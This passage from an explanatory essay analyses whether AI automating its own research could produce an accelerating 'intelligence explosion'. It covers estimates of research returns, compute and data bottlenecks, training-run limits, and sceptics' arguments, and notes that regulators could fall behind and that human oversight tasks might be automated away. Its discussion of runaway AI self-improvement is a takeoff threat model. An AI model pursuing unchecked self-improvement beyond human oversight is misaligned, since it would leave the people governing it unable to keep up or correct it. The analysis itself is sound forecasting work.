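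Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort can be useful at once. Better tools raise the ceiling. Examples include software that lets many AI agents work together on a project and a simulator that lets engineers test factory changes in parallel. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as research effort, Jones's equation still gives the right answer. If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but later. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

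AI systems doing research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers, because a new copy can start with everything its colleagues know and read all their code and experiment logs. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-off increase in the ceiling. Researchers have barely studied how fast the ceiling would rise after that. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period, to find the group size at which additional agents mostly repeat others' work. This experiment would be fairly cheap, and it would show whether a jump of the size calculated above is plausible.

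### Estimating r from past progress

There is a simple way to get r from history. If efficiency grew at a steady rate over some period, the growth in research effort must have exactly offset the rising difficulty of the work. In Jones's equation this means that λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency, so:

r = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

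r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort. This ratio is also needed to predict what happens after automation, when each doubling of efficiency supplies the next doubling of effort.

Ho and Whitfill applied this idea to computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error) and language models. They used existing estimates of the average rate of software progress in each field to measure efficiency, and counted the papers published each year in OpenAlex, a public catalogue, to measure effort. They used Bayesian statistics to work out which values of r fitted the data.

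The central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9. For language models, the estimate was 1.89, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. For computer vision, it was 1.26, with an interval from 0.73 to 2.09. Reinforcement learning had the widest interval, from 0.38 to 2.71. Only the interval for language models was entirely above 1.

These intervals probably understate the uncertainty, because counting papers is a crude way to measure effort. Language models rely heavily on residual connections, a design feature that came largely from computer vision, but computer vision papers don't count as effort on language models. Including all of them would be wrong too, since most had nothing to do with language. The data on progress are not much better, because Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for each field and had to assume that progress was steady.

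Ho and Whitfill also assembled figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Its spending on compute grew at a rate of about 1.3 a year and its staff at about 0.85, while the efficiency of language models grew at about 1.1. They estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of the research input. If staff account for the rest, the total input grew at about 1.15 a year, so r is 1.1 ÷ 1.15, or just below 1. This calculation leaves out research done elsewhere that OpenAI benefited from. Ho and Whitfill think that academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it would lower the growth rate of the total input and raise r.

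Computer chess has the best-documented progress of any subfield, and it gives the least support for an explosion. Chess programs have had ratings for decades, so researchers can follow their improvement year by year instead of relying on an average. In Tadepalli's list of published estimates, computer chess has the lowest central value, 0.83, with an interval from 0.53 to 1.12. Chess programs are not very similar to language models, so this estimate shouldn't count for too much.

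Chan and colleagues give several reasons why r could be higher or lower than estimated. Compute grew very quickly over the period the estimates cover, and some apparent software progress may have depended on that growth, in which case r would be lower when compute is constant. But most estimates consider only a model's initial training, and counting improvements in later training and in the tools that developers build around a model could raise r. Ho and Whitfill add that accounting for the compute that experiments need could bring all their estimates below 1.

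On balance, the evidence leans towards an r somewhat above 1. But it is too weak to distinguish 0.8 from 1.5 with any confidence, and the worked example shows how much the outcomes differ between those values.

### A tenfold pace in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues use these estimates to calculate how quickly progress could accelerate after full automation. They average the central values for the three subfields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of efficiency would then take about 76% as long as the previous one. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements currently take to double training efficiency. The second would take 3.4 months and the third 2.6. After about eight and a half doublings, or 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

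The same acceleration took 4.1 years in the worked example above, although r was higher there. The formula for g(t) uses the difference between λ and β, not their ratio, r. That difference is 0.39 in Chan and colleagues' calculation and 0.20 in the example. The larger difference alone would reduce the 4.1 years to about 2.1. The rest of the reduction comes from the faster starting pace in their calculation, since efficiency in the example initially takes more than seven months to double.

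So r determines whether the loop accelerates, while the speed depends on the difference between the exponents and on the starting pace. The difference is much harder to estimate than the ratio. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, as if researchers never got in one another's way. Ho and Whitfill consider exponents above 1 unrealistic. They say the available data are too thin to estimate the exponents separately, but hope the ratio is still about right.

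If both exponents were half as large, at 0.70 and 0.505, r would still be 1.39 and the steady-growth formula would fit the historical data equally well. Progress would then take about 2.7 years to reach the tenfold pace. The figure of a year and a half therefore depends on the size of the exponents, which is the part of the estimate that the data support least.

When progress accelerates more slowly, efficiency also has to rise further before progress reaches a given pace. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, efficiency rises about 370-fold by the time progress is ten times as fast, compared with 100,000-fold in the worked example. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 because computation has physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are. If algorithms could become only a thousand times more efficient, progress could become ten times as fast in their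 calculation but not in the worked example.

The calculation also assumes that r stays at its historical level and that no other bottleneck appears. It is best read as showing how fast self-improvement could accelerate if nothing slowed it.

### Growth without infinity

When r is above 1, the formula for g(t) eventually gives an infinite growth rate. In the worked example with r = 1.5, the pace doubles in 2.3 years, then in 1.1 years, and then in about seven months. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many fit into about 4.5 years. Mathematicians call this a singularity. On a graph, the curve climbs towards a vertical line, called an asymptote, but never crosses it.

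Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. He thinks the models are useful if they describe part of the path well, in the way that an exponential curve describes the early growth of a population that will later run out of food. His complaint is that they make a singularity look like the automatic result of growth that is faster than exponential. (Ord's own r is the exponent 1 + λ − β, so it would be 1.2 in the example where λ/β is 1.5. Both are above 1 in exactly the same cases.)

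One of Ord's counterexamples is the equation dA/dt = A log A. Its solution is a double exponential, A0^(e^t), where A0 is the starting level. The growth rate itself grows exponentially, so each doubling of the pace takes as long as the one before. If every doubling took 2.3 years, progress would be ten times as fast after about seven and a half years, and it would keep accelerating forever without reaching infinity. Growth might follow this path if each researcher became slightly more productive as the number of researchers increased. Ord admits that this possibility is narrow and that a little duplicated work would be enough to prevent it.

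His other, stronger argument is that A rises continuously in Jones's equation, but real feedback happens in steps. When a microphone is too close to a speaker, the howl gets louder in a series of jumps. At a distance of thirty metres the jumps are about a tenth of a second apart, so people often don't notice them and a continuous equation works well enough. It may work less well for AI research, where one turn of the loop can take months.

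If every turn of the loop takes the same time, there can be no singularity, because only a finite number of turns can happen before any given date and each adds a finite amount. If improvement is proportional to A², for example, the continuous equation has a vertical asymptote, but a loop with turns of fixed length grows only as a double exponential. To reach infinity, the length of a turn has to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many turns to fit into a finite period.

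Ord illustrates this with a scenario that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. AI systems doing research double the speed of computers in two years. Because they run on those computers, they now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. The total time approaches four years. But if successive rounds of improvement took one year, then half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total time would grow without limit, and there would be no singularity, however much AI improved in each round.

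Ord considers it very unlikely that the time each round of self-improvement takes can get close to zero. Some rounds are quick, such as an AI rewriting the program that gives it its tools, but he expects these to run out of improvements soon if the model itself doesn't change. Others need a training run, or a new generation of chipmaking equipment that takes decades to develop. He therefore expects growth in an explosion to accelerate while AI replaces people and rounds get shorter, then continue at a steady, much faster exponential rate once rounds can't get any shorter, and finally level off as AI approaches some limit.

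For people trying to keep up, the main consequence is that accelerating growth does not imply a singularity by any particular date. If AI improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, that pattern could continue forever without a singularity, even though the continuous models might suggest that one was near. Ord also shows that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity, because growth could always slow down or accelerate further later. He would like governments to consider requiring AI companies to report their generation times, which are much easier to observe than intelligence.

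The argument that humans can keep up also depends on generation time, because it needs generations to be far enough apart. Suppose the time between generations shortens from four months to one month and then can't get any shorter. This scenario has no singularity, but a regulator who needs a year to respond to each new system would be eleven systems behind by the time a response was ready, up from two.

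Ord warns against taking comfort from his result. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would still bring what would otherwise have been a decade of progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines an *intelligence explosion* as capabilities becoming infinite in finite time. It uses *self-sustaining acceleration* for the case in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress without any increase in human labour or training compute. Ord's argument makes an intelligence explosion in this sense much less likely, but only self-sustaining acceleration is needed for people to fall behind.

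### Adding chips and money to the loop

These calculations hold compute constant, but companies are buying more of it every year. Extra compute runs extra AI researchers, which can sustain a loop that would otherwise fade. In the example with r = 0.75, suppose compute doubles every year. Efficiency growth then settles at three doublings for each doubling of compute, or an eightfold improvement every year. Growth continues at that rate, without accelerating or fading, as long as compute keeps doubling every year.

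Growth could explode if the extra compute resulted from better AI. With the same exponents, growth would accelerate if every three doublings of efficiency led to more than one doubling of compute. The software loop would still be too weak to accelerate alone, and the hardware loop might be too, but each would provide researchers for the other.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model a network of industries in which research in one can make research in the others more productive. They describe two kinds of feedback. One is technological, as when better software helps engineers design chips that then run more AI software researchers. The other is economic, because higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a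 simple simulation fitted to recent trends in AI, automating all software research and only 5% of research in other sectors produced a singularity within six years.

The 5% is the most surprising part of this result. In this simulation, a small amount of automation outside software is enough for an explosion. That weakens a common argument against an explosion driven by software alone, which is that robots can't yet build factories or run physical laboratories. An estimate of r for software slightly below 1 would therefore be less reassuring than it seems.

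The six-year figure is less certain. If a new generation of chips takes years to design and manufacture, the hardware loop can repeat only a few times in that period, and Ord's argument rules out a singularity if each cycle of every loop takes some minimum time. The figure is better read as a sign that growth could become extremely fast within about six years of such automation. Davidson and colleagues also find that tasks that resist automation don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

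### More researchers or better ones?

In most of these models, usually called models of an intelligence explosion, the AI does not become more intelligent. When A doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers of the same ability. Ord says "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion" would be a more accurate name. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would arguably have little effect on the world.

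The practical reason for modelling it this way is that nobody knows how to convert intelligence into numbers of researchers, or whether doubling researchers' intelligence is worth as much as doubling their number. Chan and colleagues consider a version in which A measures how efficiently a company can train more capable models. For the equation to work, they have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to A, an assumption they describe as potentially questionable.

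Ord treats the labour model as a lower bound, since the AIs doing the research could also work on becoming more intelligent whenever that was more useful. This seems right if AI can already do every part of the research. If it can't, the model could be too optimistic, since it assumes that enough mediocre researchers can replace a genius. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

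Tadepalli's own model separates efficiency from capability, which he defines as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Self-improvement accelerates only if both improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks faster and faster, but progress is still limited by how quickly people finish theirs. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more and more tasks.

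Each part has its own r. For efficiency, Tadepalli estimates r at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, by dividing the growth rate of efficiency (0.92 a year) by the growth rate of research staff (0.86). He mainly uses the efficiency of running models, which determines how many AI researchers a company can run, whereas earlier estimates used the efficiency of training models.

Tadepalli measures capability by the time horizon, a metric from the AI evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes slightly under half of that growth to software. From the distribution of METR's task lengths, he concludes that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. This gives capability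 returns of 3.45, well above 1.

The 60% figure is uncertain because METR chose its tasks to test AI models, and their lengths may not match how researchers spend their time. If very long projects make up a larger share of real research, each doubling would automate less. But even at the bottom of the range Tadepalli considers for this distribution, capability returns stay at about 1.4 if his other central estimates are right. Efficiency is therefore more likely to limit the loop, at least among the factors in his model.

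Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published range of evidence, and the loop accelerated in 49% of them. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on how he chose the ranges. The simulations are more useful for deciding what researchers should measure next. The loop never accelerated in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it accelerated in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten.

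## What could hold self-improvement back?

The calculation that AI progress will be ten times faster within a year and a half assumes that AI research needs only researchers. The research also needs chips for experiments, training data, people for the tasks AI can't do, and time to train models. A shortage of any of these could slow self-improvement. So could the research getting harder as it advances, an effect several sceptics think is much stronger than the published estimates of r suggest.

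### Compute for experiments

A researcher with an idea for a better training method usually has to test it, which takes chips. If a company had a hundred times as many AI researchers but no more chips, the gain would depend on how well each could work with fewer experiments.

Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. Imagine a laboratory with ten researchers and enough compute for ten large experiments a month. If careful reasoning and tests on tiny models can answer most of its questions, extra researchers will get more out of the same chips, and labour and compute are substitutes. They are complements if only a large experiment can show whether an idea works in a large model, because a thousand researchers could still test only ten ideas a month. They might pick better ideas, but most of their ideas would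 go untested.

The usual formula for combining the two is:

research effort = (γK^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

K is compute, L is labour and γ (gamma) is the weight of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), is 0 for perfect complements and above 1 for substitutes. Suppose the two inputs have equal weight and labour rises a hundredfold while compute stays the same. With σ at 2.58, research effort rises about 35-fold. With σ at 1, it rises tenfold. With σ at 0.5, it less than doubles, however many more researchers are added. With σ at 0, it doesn't rise at all.

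*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to estimate σ from how much staff and compute AI companies buy. Its data consist of 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each observation, Whitfill and Wu estimated the number of staff, their average pay, the compute available for research and the cost of renting it. Compute became much cheaper relative to pay over that period. The more companies responded by buying extra compute per employee, the easier it must be to substitute compute for staff.

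Each 1% rise in pay relative to the price of compute went with about 2.6% more research compute per employee, which gives a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34). On this estimate, AI researchers could make up for a lack of chips, and whether the loop accelerates would depend on r.

Frontier models had become far larger, so a near-frontier experiment needed more compute every year. Whitfill and Wu then made a single change, replacing the amount of compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could support. This time they estimated σ at −0.10. σ can't be negative in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value for perfect complements.

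The same purchases lead to opposite conclusions about whether compute can replace people, because compute became cheaper while experiments became more expensive. If the price of compute falls by a factor of ten but the frontier model uses a hundred times as much of it, an experiment at frontier scale costs ten times as much. A company that spends a growing share of its budget on something that is getting cheaper is using it in place of people. If the price is rising instead, the company apparently can't do without it.

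Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, even with a high r, software progress could explode only if ideas got easier to find as algorithms improved. In that case, human researchers could have set off the explosion without AI. If σ is exactly 1 and compute makes up two thirds of the research input, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for OpenAI, r would have to exceed 3, well above any of their central estimates.

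Both estimates of σ have serious weaknesses. Taking the size of frontier models into account reversed the result based on raw compute, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure. The version with experiments depends on a number that Whitfill and Wu did not observe. According to a news report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. In effect, they assumed that the number of frontier experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that this estimate could be badly wrong.

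Whitfill and Wu also repeated both calculations with different data and methods. With experiments, σ was always close to 0 or below it. With raw compute, it ranged from 0.89 to 2.77. They describe these results as qualitatively similar to their main ones, but the 0.89, which came from a different way of calculating compute prices, is below 1 and so points to complements. The case for substitutes is therefore less robust than the case for complements, although it uses better data.

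Companies may be able to get around the problem by learning more from small experiments. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and more research could improve those predictions. More efficient algorithms don't help by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and frontier training runs by the same proportion.

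METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's recent progress was about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says that a doubling from extra labour is enough to rule out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, though he still thinks it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck somewhat later. In the formula, with σ at 0.5, research effort can at most double if compute has a weight of one half, but it can rise as much as tenfold if the weight is one tenth, so a company whose pace has doubled could be at its ceiling or far below it.

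### Tasks that AI can't do

Suppose a research project takes a hundred days, and AI can do ninety days' worth of the work a hundred times as fast. Those ninety days shrink to less than one. The other ten don't change, so the project takes 10.9 days, and the overall speed-up is about 9, not 100. In general:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the work that AI does and s is how many times faster AI does it. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. They use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors when part of it has to run in sequence.

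| Share of the work AI does | Speed-up if AI is 100 times as fast | Limit if AI is infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 9 | 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 91 | 1,000 |
| 100% | 100 | none |

If AI automates a share p of the work, the speedup is limited to 1/(1 − p), so the limit doubles whenever the work left for people halves. Automating the first half of a job raises the limit from 1 to 2, while going from 98% to 99% raises it from 50 to 100. Each further task therefore matters more than the one before, and a company could automate most of its research with modest results, then gain far more from the last few percent. If each doubling of AI's time horizon automates 60% of the remaining human work, as Tadepalli estimated, it raises the limit two and a half times.

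In *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, the software engineer Steve Newman (2023) reaches the same limits by treating automation as an increase in staff. If AI takes over half the tasks, people can move to the other half, which is roughly like having twice as many researchers. Automating 90% is like having ten times as many. With the λ of 0.6 from the earlier worked example, ten times the researchers would produce roughly four times the progress.

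Nobody has good data on which tasks AI will take longest to automate. In a September 2026 note, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI to take over anything that people understand well enough to specify as a task. People would be left with the work between those tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. He cites the precedent of software engineering, where AI already writes nearly all the code for many teams, but they release new versions only moderately faster.

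*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) gives some direct evidence from an experiment in which agents worked on two questions that human researchers had already spent months answering but had not published. The agents managed all the engineering, but the human researchers rejected both papers the agents wrote. Two papers are a very small sample. The researchers knew the papers were AI-written and may have preferred their own approach, and the team that ran the experiment acknowledges having a known position in this debate. Still, the result fits Narayanan's view that AI does the specified work but falls short on the judgement around it.

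Narayanan would like people to remain a bottleneck, because the tasks they keep also let them oversee the rest of the work. But companies in a race have a strong incentive to automate those tasks. The bottleneck would offer protection only as long as companies chose to keep it or governments made them.

### Learning without an answer key

AlphaZero learned chess in about four hours because it could play against itself and the rules determined who won. Models can learn mathematics and coding in a similar way, by training on their own attempts that pass a check. Most other work has no quick check, so a model has to learn from records of what people did or by trying things in the real world.

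Training data from people and from real-world experience could both run short. According to Chan and colleagues, text on the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress, and people may struggle to demonstrate skills to a system that is already better than they are. Learning by trying things in the real world is slow. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026) compares AlphaZero, which learned in hours through simulated practice, with self-driving cars, whose developers also used simulation but needed decades because safety limits how quickly a car can learn on real roads.

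Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, told Transformer that the need for practical experience will slow AI research. People learn through experience how to design experiments, judge which ideas are promising and run enormous computer clusters, and much of what they learn is never written down. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, Reed thinks it would take months to collect enough recordings, the first attempt to train on them would fail, and developers would need more time to learn how to use such data. Many delays like this could lengthen a takeoff by several years. Peter McIntyre, who heads a company that builds practice environments for AI models, describes a similar shortage of expertise today. His company needs expert attackers to teach models to resist attacks, but the number available to hire is limited.

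Davidson answers that AI could learn to learn from less data. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to drive a car, so a far more efficient learning method must be possible, and automated researchers might find it quickly. A system that had learned one field efficiently might then need only a little data from the next. AI companies also spend billions of dollars a year on outside data already, and Davidson expects the market to solve the data problem. But the human example doesn't show how long a more efficient method will take to find, and Reed thinks finding new paradigms is what automated researchers will be worst at.

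AI research itself may be an easier case. In *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues that AI research resembles mathematics because AI can check the results and practise thousands of times. Patel has also been sceptical of AI's abilities. Transformer quotes him on the huge number of expert examples a model would need in each new field. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he recalls arguing for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities, although he now expects superintelligence by 2030.

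The AI researcher Nathan Lambert disputes how far the comparison with mathematics goes. In *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay in his newsletter Interconnects, he writes that agents are good at improving one number, such as how well a model predicts unseen text, but that a better score doesn't always make the model more useful. In the last stages of training, more than 90% of the difficulty is in gaining the final 1 to 3% of performance without making the model worse at something else. The best researchers balance many measures at once, which Lambert considers a different skill from improving one.

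Patel seems to be right that AI can check much of AI research faster than it can check work in medicine or law. Lambert's objection applies to the final judgement of whether a new model is better overall, which companies make far less often than they test a change to the code. A lack of data would therefore probably slow the software loop less than it slows AI's progress in other fields. So AI could become far better than people at designing AI while people were still better at running a hospital. According to Transformer, the two sides mostly disagree about how long it will take to get the data, with estimates ranging from months to twenty years or more.

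### Training runs that take months

If every improvement had to wait for a new training run of three months or more, AI could improve itself at most four times a year, however fast the AI researchers thought. Each improvement could still be large. Four doublings of efficiency would multiply it by 16, and four tenfold gains would multiply it by 10,000.

Chan and colleagues mention two ways a company can avoid a long wait for training. It can keep improving a model it has already trained, through further training or better tools. This is quick, but Ord expects such gains to run out. It can also use more efficient methods to reach a given level of capability with less training.

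As progress sped up, companies would have reason to shorten their training runs. A company that cuts a run from three months to one on the same chips gives up two thirds of the training compute. Algorithmic efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months. At that pace, making up for the lost compute takes about seven months, so the long run makes sense. If progress were ten times as fast, it would take about three weeks. The company could then wait three weeks, train for one month and have an equally good model in under two months instead of three. Nobody knows how short a useful run can be, but Ord would expect growth to stop accelerating once runs could get no shorter.

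### A loop that loses strength

Newman mainly argues that positive feedback often fades. He imagines a manufacturer that spends $10 million a year on production and invests $5 million in research that makes the process 3% more efficient. This saves $300,000 a year, so the research takes more than sixteen years to pay for itself. The savings can fund more research, but much less than the original $5 million did. Teachers train other teachers, and better chips run better chip-design software, but neither feedback loop has led to runaway improvement.

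These comparisons show that feedback doesn't have to lead to explosive growth, but they don't measure how strong the feedback is in AI, and Newman didn't claim they did. He thought AI systems as good as the best human researchers might double the pace of progress for some years or merely stop it from slowing down, and he left open what superhuman ones would do. Two of the signs he suggested watching for have since appeared. AI has gone beyond the routine coding he saw in 2023, and models in some fields produce part of their own training data.

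In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist known for early forecasts of cheap solar power, estimated that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. In the simplest picture, a self-sustaining loop turns a 10% improvement into another 10%, and so on. A loop with a fifth to a tenth of that strength turns the same 10% into another 1 to 2%, then 0.1 to 0.4%, so the total gain would level off between about 11% and 12.5%.

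In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), Naam summarises figures from the AI companies. OpenAI's models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than coding benchmarks had suggested. The company used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before, but each researcher ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. Longer training and longer thinking both bring steeply diminishing returns, and Anthropic reported that it needed more powerful AI just to maintain its pace. Naam also argues that running many agents in parallel mainly makes work faster. It helps much less with solving harder problems, and the benefit may stop growing.

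Each doubling of tokens went with only about 7% more experiments, but this comparison may be a poor measure of the loop. If the supply of chips limits the number of experiments, extra AI labour will lead to better-chosen experiments instead of more of them. Some of the tokens probably also went to work unrelated to experiments. Any estimate like Naam's depends most on the step from more capable AI to faster research. In a July note for METR (2026), Whitfill and the economist Tom Cunningham call this the most uncertain relationship in their own model of the loop. Naam describes his calibration as tentative and says he could be the next forecaster to underestimate AI.

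METR's finding about Anthropic, which appeared less than six weeks after Naam's essay, undercuts his point that progress showed no sign of accelerating and bears directly on the uncertain step. Davidson concludes that a moderate rise in AI capability brought a much larger increase in research labour than he had expected. He changed his view of the later steps in the loop less, and describes his overall update towards an explosion as moderate. A doubling of pace makes a loop strength of a tenth or a fifth harder to believe, but it doesn't prove that the loop can sustain itself, because a weak loop can also produce a large one-time gain.

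Naam was still sceptical at the end of November. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares the length of tasks AI can handle on benchmarks with the length it can handle in practice inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, he finds that estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than influential forecasts implied. This is good evidence that AI cannot yet run long projects alone, but weaker evidence against faster progress, because AI that completes only short tasks can still save researchers a great deal of time.

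Other sceptics look at cost. Smith summarises an analysis by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress has accelerated but each unit of it has cost more than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Newman had proposed a similar test, in which needing exponential spending to sustain progress counts as evidence against a takeoff. Rising costs make a takeoff less likely but can't rule it out, because growth in Jones's equation can accelerate even while ideas get harder to find.

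Lambert accepts that AI will become central to its own development. He calls the result "lossy self-improvement" because each gain only partly carries over to the next. One person can use three or four agents very productively, but few could think of 300 useful tasks for agents every day, and he expects AI managers to have the same difficulty. Copies of one model also tend to produce the same ideas. People decide who gets the chips, and Lambert doubts that any company would let an AI experiment unsupervised with billions of dollars' worth of compute. He expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

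Friction doesn't necessarily stop self-improvement from accelerating. If each gain would otherwise lead to one three times as large, and friction destroys half of it, the next gain is still one and a half times the last. Lambert identifies plausible losses but doesn't estimate their size, so his argument can't show that they are large enough to prevent acceleration. But the acceleration at Anthropic doesn't refute him, because he predicted a huge step in 2026 and warned that the start of an S-shaped curve feels exponential.

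### Which brakes would stop it?

An obstacle can stop an acceleration only if it grows as fast as the AI workforce. The rising difficulty of research would stop it if r is below 1, though only after any initial jump. A shortage of compute would stop it if σ is close to 0, because extra AI researchers would then add almost nothing.

If σ is between 0 and 1, the pace of progress would instead rise towards a limit set by compute, which only more chips could raise. Tasks that AI can't do would also limit the pace, but this limit would rise as AI learned more of them. If AI eventually learned them all, they would only have delayed the acceleration. Minimum training times would limit the pace too, because they restrict how often AI can improve itself, although a large gain from each round could partly make up for that.

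A lack of data looks more like a delay. It could hold AI back for years in fields where learning takes real-world trials, but hardly at all where a computer can check the answer. Whitfill and Cunningham considered most of these possibilities in their July note and did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them, so they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Delaying the speed-up can help people keep up more than capping it. If the remaining human tasks limited AI progress to a tenfold speed-up, a law that took two years to pass would arrive after twenty years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the speed-up first required five years of data collection, legislators would have time to pass the law before it began.

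## What do scaling and algorithmic progress show about the pace?

People would have more time to adapt if AI progress stayed at its present pace for years before speeding up. Several long-running measures could show whether the speed-up has already begun. Nearly all of them show fast progress, but fast progress isn't necessarily accelerating. If effective compute grows tenfold every year, the pace is high but constant. A strengthening feedback loop would produce tenfold growth one year and perhaps twentyfold the next.

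### What more compute buys

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Its loss measures how badly it does this. The loss is the average, over all tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect model would have a loss of 0. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so some researchers call it log-perplexity.

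In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power of training compute:

loss = (C0 / C)^α

C is the compute, C0 is a constant, and α (alpha) was about 0.05 for the models they trained. Because α is so small, the compute needed for better predictions grows quickly. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0. Reducing it to 2.7 takes (3.0/2.7)^20, or about 8 times as much compute. The next reduction of 0.3 multiplies the compute by about 10.5, and the one after that by about 14. Together, the three reductions take about 1,250 times the original compute. Later versions of the law add a minimum loss, because nobody can predict text perfectly, and reductions near that minimum take even more compute.

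Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, notes on a talk by OpenAI staff, records the company's convention that each whole number in a GPT name stands for a hundredfold increase in compute. Under the 2020 scaling law, that increase lowers the loss by only about a fifth.

Scaling laws therefore suggested that progress would be steady as long as funding continued. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimated, the three gains take about 11, 12 and 14 months. But part of that tenfold growth comes from companies spending 2.5 times as much each year, which they can't do forever. If spending stayed flat, better chips and algorithms would still multiply effective compute by 4.5 a year, and the first gain would take about 17 months.

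This pattern is close to the one in the argument that humans can keep up, where progress comes in small, fairly regular steps. It holds only while efficiency improves at its usual rate, which self-improvement could change.

### How much comes from better methods

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by comparing how much compute two methods need for the same result. For some time, the standard estimate for language models came from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. They fitted a scaling law, in which better methods act like extra compute, to more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. Their results implied an efficiency gain of about 22,000 times over the whole period.

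In *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (November 2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of that gain. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period, which together accounted for less than a tenfold gain. From other published work, they estimated that the innovations they hadn't tested multiplied this by less than 10. The combined gain was less than 100-fold, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

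Gundlach and colleagues then compared methods at different amounts of compute. They found that the transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows than the loss of the LSTM, a design language models commonly used before the transformer. This explains why the transformer helps large models much more than small ones. By extrapolating to larger models, they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers.

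Suppose, for example, that an old design has an exponent of 0.05 and a new one has 0.06, and they perform equally well at some small amount of compute. With a thousand times more compute, the new design is about 4 times as efficient as the old one, and with a million times more, it is about 16 times as efficient. Measured efficiency has quadrupled between those two points because the company bought more chips, although nobody improved the design.

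A software loop running on a fixed number of chips would not produce gains of this kind. A hundredfold gain is less than half of a 22,000-fold gain on a logarithmic scale. Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of r for language models was 1.89, and r is proportional to the growth rate of efficiency. If the same correction applied to their data, r would fall below 0.9, and a fully automated loop would slow down instead of accelerating.

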